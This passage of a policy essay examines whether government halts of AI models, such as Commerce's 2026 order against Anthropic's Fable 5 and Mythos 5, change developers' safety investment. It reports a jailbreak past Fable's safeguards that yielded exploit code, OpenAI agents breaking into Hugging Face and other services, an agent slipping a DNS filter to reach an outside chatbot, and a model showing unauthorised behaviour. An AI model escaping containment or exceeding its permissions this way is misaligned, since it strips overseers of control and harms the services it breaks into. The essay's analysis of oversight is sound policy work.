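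The ban was also easy to evade. Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, and made more use of Tor, an anonymity network. Programmers could still use rival tools, including GitHub Copilot. These studies therefore measure the loss of one product that some people could still reach, and don't address whether the halt made ChatGPT safer.

### The order against DeepSeek

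In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar emergency order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. This time, the service did not return within a month under an agreed list of changes.

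A halt gives officials bargaining power only over a developer that wants to return to the market, and OpenAI had more to lose than DeepSeek. OpenAI was selling subscriptions in Europe and had set up its Irish subsidiary a week before the Italian order, so it had good reason to satisfy a European regulator. DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and had published its model's weights, which anyone could run without the company's help.

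### How Commerce came to halt Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new Mythos model was too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to 12 US technology and financial companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme later became a source of conflict. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 more organisations, after which Anthropic added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

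On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities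 of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

At 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not do so, and shortly after 5 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting foreign access to them. The letter's legal basis is doubtful. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had suspended both models for everyone.

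Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks were deadlocked. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider currently impossible. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the talks later went better, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less involved.

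On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable. That order makes sense if officials were judging the users as well as the model, but it means stronger safeguards alone were not enough to get Fable restored sooner. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

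### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account on June 13. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Sacks said, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused, as Tom's Hardware reports. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

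Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the method essentially involved asking Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws, and that those flaws were minor and already known. A source familiar with Anthropic said the government had never warned it of a national security threat before the ultimatum. But an administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model.

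In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to take Fable down, and Anthropic did not do so until the letter came. The accounts differ mainly on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also write the same demonstration of an attack.

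Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but outside experts broadly agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software normally ask. According to the Atlantic Council, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable was not uniquely dangerous.

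The government's worry could be reasonable even if Anthropic's tests were accurate. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, getting past the barrier between the public and a much stronger model mattered more than what Amazon extracted, because the next attempt might get further.

Anthropic's answer depends on how its classifiers work. They block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets responses to requests within this margin, but not to anything dangerous. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June was of this type. If so, Amazon's success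 showed that the margin was working as intended, but not how well the safeguards would withstand a more determined attacker.

### What Anthropic changed

The most concrete change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but that figure does not show how well Fable resists other techniques. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

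The classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. At launch, an Anthropic employee had told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests and was working on improvements. The order pushed the company to block more of them, at least for a while. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicts that the new restrictions will make Fable even harder to use for defending software.

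The classifier satisfied officials and made Fable less helpful to users, but on Anthropic's evidence it probably did little to protect the public from this technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. An attacker could also go directly to another company's model.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

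- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale could therefore help officials avoid halting a model over a minor fault and help developers see which faults to fix first. But Commerce has not committed to using one. To find serious jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to report them and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

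The company made four commitments about its future work with the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and will assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
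- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These commitments are hard to count as safety investment, because Anthropic gave no figures for staff or computing power and had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The promise to report jailbreaks could matter more, because officials would learn of faults that only the company had found, which they could also use to justify another halt.

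Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three things Anthropic had agreed to do: look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that his department could restore the restrictions if the company fell short or circumstances changed. None of the three reported undertakings specifies how strong a model's safeguards have to be.

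### Safety work that came before the order

Anthropic made some of its largest reported efforts on Fable before June 12. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It made the safety margin much larger than for any earlier model, knowing this would annoy users. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks, a change that it said had real drawbacks with customers.

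Fear of some government action might have caused this, though the June order can't have. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and officials had been watching the growth of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had also spent weeks working with the agencies that were preparing the executive order of June 2 on advanced AI. Its managers may have expected trouble if Fable's safeguards looked weak. They also had ample reason to strengthen the safeguards without any threat, since they had kept the original Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and a serious attack using Fable would have badly damaged the company.

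Even the doubling may overstate the increase in safety investment. Anthropic says it moved the extra people from other teams but doesn't say which. If some came from other safety work, part of the increase for Fable came at the expense of that work.

### Limits of the Fable case as evidence

The case shows that a halt can make a developer fix a named fault within weeks. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that a credible threat of a halt raises safety investment. It involves only Anthropic, which was already unusually concerned about safety and may respond differently from its rivals. It also lacks a comparison, since no similar developer faced the same market and the same advances in hacking ability without the threat.

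The government kept its criteria for lifting the controls private. Days before the controls ended, Wingrove and Metz could not find out what Anthropic had to do to satisfy it. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks Anthropic eventually succeeded by showing what its classifiers could and couldn't do. If he is right, better safeguards helped end the halt, but another developer would not know how good its own safeguards had to be.

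Politics may have mattered as much as safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Sacks had long accused the company of using fear of AI to win favourable regulation. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. But Bessent had a plausible security concern, because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Officials also lifted the order after eighteen days, which suggests that their main aim was not to cripple the company.

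A developer that thought the order was political might instead spend more on relations with the White House and avoid public quarrels, while leaving its safeguards unchanged. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of another shutdown, could have obstructed the sale. The company's promises of closer cooperation are as consistent with wanting to protect the sale as with a new concern for safety.

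### Telling deterrence from repair

Anthropic's new classifier and most of OpenAI's changes in Italy were repairs, meaning that they fixed the faults that had led to a halt. Repairs are useful, but they don't show deterrence, in which the threat of a halt makes developers invest more in safety before anyone has found a fault.

Testing Fable's old and new safeguards against jailbreaks unlike Amazon's could show whether Anthropic fixed a single weakness or improved its defences more broadly. Suppose 20 out of 100 such techniques work on the old version. A broad improvement might cut that to 10 on the new version, while a, narrow fix would leave it at 20. The government's testers have examined both versions, so they may already have some of the data. But even a broad improvement could be a condition of getting Fable back, so it would not prove that Anthropic will take more care next time.

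Anthropic's next models offer a better test. If the company now fears a halt, it should devote more staff, computing power and time to safeguards before release than it did for Fable. More capable models need stronger safeguards anyway, so researchers would have to separate that effect from the fear of a halt. They could check whether work on hacking risks grew faster than work on harms that no official had threatened to act on. If it did, they would also need to check that Anthropic had not moved staff to hacking risks from work on those other harms.

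The government may have accidentally created a comparison group. The official who spoke to Axios said that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Developers approaching that level therefore faced a threat that those far below it did not. If the threat increases safety spending, that spending should have risen more after June 12 at developers near the threshold than at those far below it. Leading developers might have increased their spending faster anyway, so researchers would need figures from well before June, but the companies don't publish them. A developer could also respond by keeping a model just below the threshold or by using it only internally.

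Company records could show why Anthropic doubled its safeguards team in May. If managers discussed the risk of a government halt when they moved people onto the team, the threat was influencing investment in safety before anyone carried it out. Boeing's emails revealed what its employees did to avoid a training requirement, but only because Congress obtained the emails after two crashes.

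## How AI developers act when a halt is only threatened

In late June 2026, while Anthropic's two best models were still offline under the Commerce Department's order, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although nobody had ordered it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

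Cases like this are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether a threatened halt changes what developers do. But they are easy to misread, because a recent accident, commercial interest or the managers' own convictions could lead to the same decision.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. According to The Information, he said complying was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible.

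Altman's reason was commercial, but it makes sense only if he took the threat seriously. A full launch would have been the fastest route if he had expected the government to tolerate it. Suppose a day's delay costs as much as a day's halt, and OpenAI feared a sixty-day halt. Accepting a two-week delay would then be worthwhile if refusing carried more than a 23 percent chance of a halt. When Altman spoke to staff on June 24, Fable 5 had been offline for twelve days with no announced end, so such a fear was reasonable.

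OpenAI probably would not have chosen this release plan unprompted. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company called the arrangement voluntary but wrote that government approval of customers should not "become the long-term default". Anthropic, by contrast, had restricted its Mythos model in April on its own initiative.

The delay counts as a safety investment, though a small one, because early partners can find faults before the public gets a model. The reported terms covered who could use GPT-5.6, not how well its safeguards had to work.

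### Voluntary review and the September accord

According to The Decoder, the request probably stemmed from the June 2 executive order. That order told agencies to set up a framework for companies to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). Joining is optional, but a company that has just seen a rival's products taken offline may not feel free to refuse.

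Cooperating with the government doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid a halt. Anthropic had told officials about Fable's launch in advance, and the Commerce Department still halted the model. A developer might give the government early access anyway because it expects this to become compulsory. Senator Warner's July bill would require 21 days of early access, so a company that already provides it would lose little if the bill passed.

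On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk signed a broader accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. According to the text, it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts can't enforce a moral commitment. He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord.

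Some of the pact's commitments required little change from the signatories. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. The executives also had something to gain, because Trump used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres that many communities oppose, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Fear of regulation may have helped bring them to the White House, but support for the data centres would have been reason enough to sign.

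*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." The nuclear industry's institute did roughly this after Three Mile Island, but the accord's auditors report to each company's own board instead of to its rivals. Commerce halted only Anthropic's models in June, so unless AI companies expect the next halt to cover the whole industry, they also have less reason to police one another than nuclear utilities had.

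### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each job before letting it restart. The agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune.

On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI cited this finding and the break-in as reasons for the two-week training pause it announced on August 18, and said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of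 its hacking abilities.

The break-in is the simplest explanation for the August pause, since a company that has just lost control of its agents needs to repair its systems whatever Congress is doing. Public pressure was also rising. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several labs whose models had escaped from tests.

Strong customer demand may have reduced what OpenAI lost by slowing down. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it may be able to use the idle chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, and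 its new monitoring used some of the computing power it might have saved. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and warnings from former researchers, so managers had to worry about their own staff.

The cause of the second pause is clearer. On September 20, an agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and running further simulated attacks on its own systems.

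During the pause, OpenAI told its agents to try to escape from their environments and contact agents they were supposed to be separated from. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI resumed work on October 1, after eleven days, but did not announce this until October 23. In effect, it had halted itself, with a trigger and a condition for resuming, but it alone judged whether it had met that condition.

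On September 28 OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, because few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions.

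### Safety cases and containment

OpenAI has also changed its permanent rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. OpenAI's own experience shows why they are difficult, since its safety case for the run that went wrong on September 20 relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

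OpenAI set out its broader system in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make models behave. All frontier training now takes place offline, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the document.

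A new central system can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The same step took about two and a half hours in September, but this comparison overstates the improvement, because the 35 seconds exclude any time before someone gives the order. In September, monitoring flagged the agent within fifteen minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, so most of the delay came after someone was already looking. The job now also stops automatically, without waiting for an order, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

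OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This could partly offset the weakness of letting a developer judge its own pause, if the assessors are free to publish unfavourable findings.

None of this shows whether OpenAI's total safety investment rose. The August post's only cost figure is for the computing power that monitoring uses, and it gives no headcount or budget. The Future of Life Institute's survey didn't get a staff number from OpenAI either.

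### What the order of events can show

The table sets the main decisions of 2026 beside what officials, lawmakers and courts were doing at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Developers | Government, Congress and courts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | | Trump orders a voluntary review scheme |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce restricts foreign access to both |
| June 26 | OpenAI begins its limited release of GPT-5.6 | Commerce starts to loosen the restrictions |
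| July 21–23 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| August | OpenAI announces its first pause | California announces an investigation |
| September 18 | | Subscribers sue four developers over an alleged joint slowdown |
| September 20 | OpenAI's second pause begins | |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models |
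| September 29 | Executives sign the accord | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training | |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces its embedded assessors | California sues OpenAI |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes its containment rules | |

The order of events can rule out some explanations. California's subpoena and lawsuit came after the August pause, so they could have influenced it only if OpenAI expected them. In September, OpenAI stopped the faulty run within hours of the agent's escape, which makes any cause other than the escape unlikely. OpenAI decided later to stop other runs as well, and politics could have influenced that decision more.

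Close timing is weaker evidence than it looks that a developer was responding to a threat. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Florida went to court and the day before the White House meeting, but it must have tested the model earlier. It may not have chosen the date of the announcement, because The Wall Street Journal broke the story first. OpenAI also can't have arranged for four outside organisations to work on its premises in response to a lawsuit filed the same day, though it had known about California's investigation since August.

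A more basic difficulty is that the timeline has no threat-free period after June 12 to use as a comparison, because every leading US developer knew from then on that Commerce could take a model offline with one letter. Google and Meta would make a better comparison, since they faced the same bills as OpenAI but had not caused the July break-in. If they had introduced similar pauses at the same time, the threat would be a more convincing explanation than the break-in.

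### Lobbying and models kept for internal use

Developers can also respond to a threatened halt by trying to change the law behind it. On September 9, OpenAI's chief lobbyist set out the company's position in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory safety rules for the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

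Lehane describes the four bills as covering independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. None would let officials stop a model. OpenAI therefore gives up less by supporting them than it would by supporting a power to halt models, although Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

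Those shared standards would solve a commercial problem for OpenAI as well as a safety problem. The company argued in a later proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models exceeded an agreed level of capability. OpenAI did not specify the levels or how a developer would pass the check. A company could sincerely want such a rule and also want its rivals to bear the same burden.

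Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain as caution alone. The bill it circulated in October would require officials to go to court before blocking a model. A developer that gets such a clause into law lowers its chance of a halt without spending anything on its models. After the June order, however, Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a judge involved.

Developers might also respond by no longer releasing their best models. Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their stated worry was the models' behaviour,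 but a developer that feared a halt on release might also keep its best models internal.

Keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, as Anthropic itself told Axios. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The models employees use can also reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, and researchers sometimes run far larger systems than the public gets. OpenAI gives the example of a group of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Letting officials halt only releases would push developers towards internal use, which is harder for outsiders to monitor.

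### The antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown

A joint pause would remove the fear of falling behind rivals, and Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of coordinating one during a staff meeting in September. But US law restricts such agreements. On September 18, a week after that report, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

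The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers usually complain about prices, but they can also complain that competitors agreed to supply less or improve their products more slowly. The subscribers' main difficulty is proving that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Several executives can favour a slowdown without promising one another anything. A real negotiation over a joint pause would give the subscribers some of the evidence they need.

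Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman was right about pauses a company decides on alone, such as the two OpenAI carried out, because the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not cover them. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might make lawyers less nervous about meetings on testing methods, which probably pose little legal risk anyway, but a binding agreement between companies to stop training would still be legally dangerous.

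A government order would largely remove this obstacle. If the state orders every frontier developer to stop, none has to make a deal with its rivals. An order also binds a company that would have refused to join a voluntary pause.

A request or a White House ceremony offers much less protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The September accord is unlikely to violate antitrust law, because audits and board committees don't restrict what companies sell. A pause that officials merely encouraged could violate it. The voluntary agreements that a president can approve under the Defense Production Act offer a middle course.

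### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

In all these cases the state wanted developers to be more careful, or at least to release models more slowly. The Pentagon, however, wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When Anthropic refused despite a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon labelled Claude a supply chain risk in March 2026.

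The label punished a developer for keeping a safeguard, though it was not a halt. In an invented example, a safety halt and a punishment like this would each cost a developer $1 billion. Stronger safeguards cut the chance of a halt from 30 to 10 percent, which saves the developer $200 million on average. But if they also raise the chance of punishment from zero to 15 percent, the average saving falls to $50 million. A company that cared only about money might then decide the safeguards were not worth building.

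Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost military business and faced a long legal fight with mixed results for refusing, so the threat can't explain its decision. The most natural explanation is that it believed in those limits, though it may also have worried that its researchers would leave or its other customers would lose trust in it. A developer with strong enough reasons of its own can resist a state threat, so a threat meant to improve safety could also fail against a developer equally determined to take risks.

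Other companies that want government contracts may have learned to avoid Anthropic's trouble by never putting such limits in their terms. They could still invest heavily in stopping criminals from misusing their models, because the Pentagon doesn't object to that. The safeguards most at risk are the ones that restrict what the government itself may do with AI.
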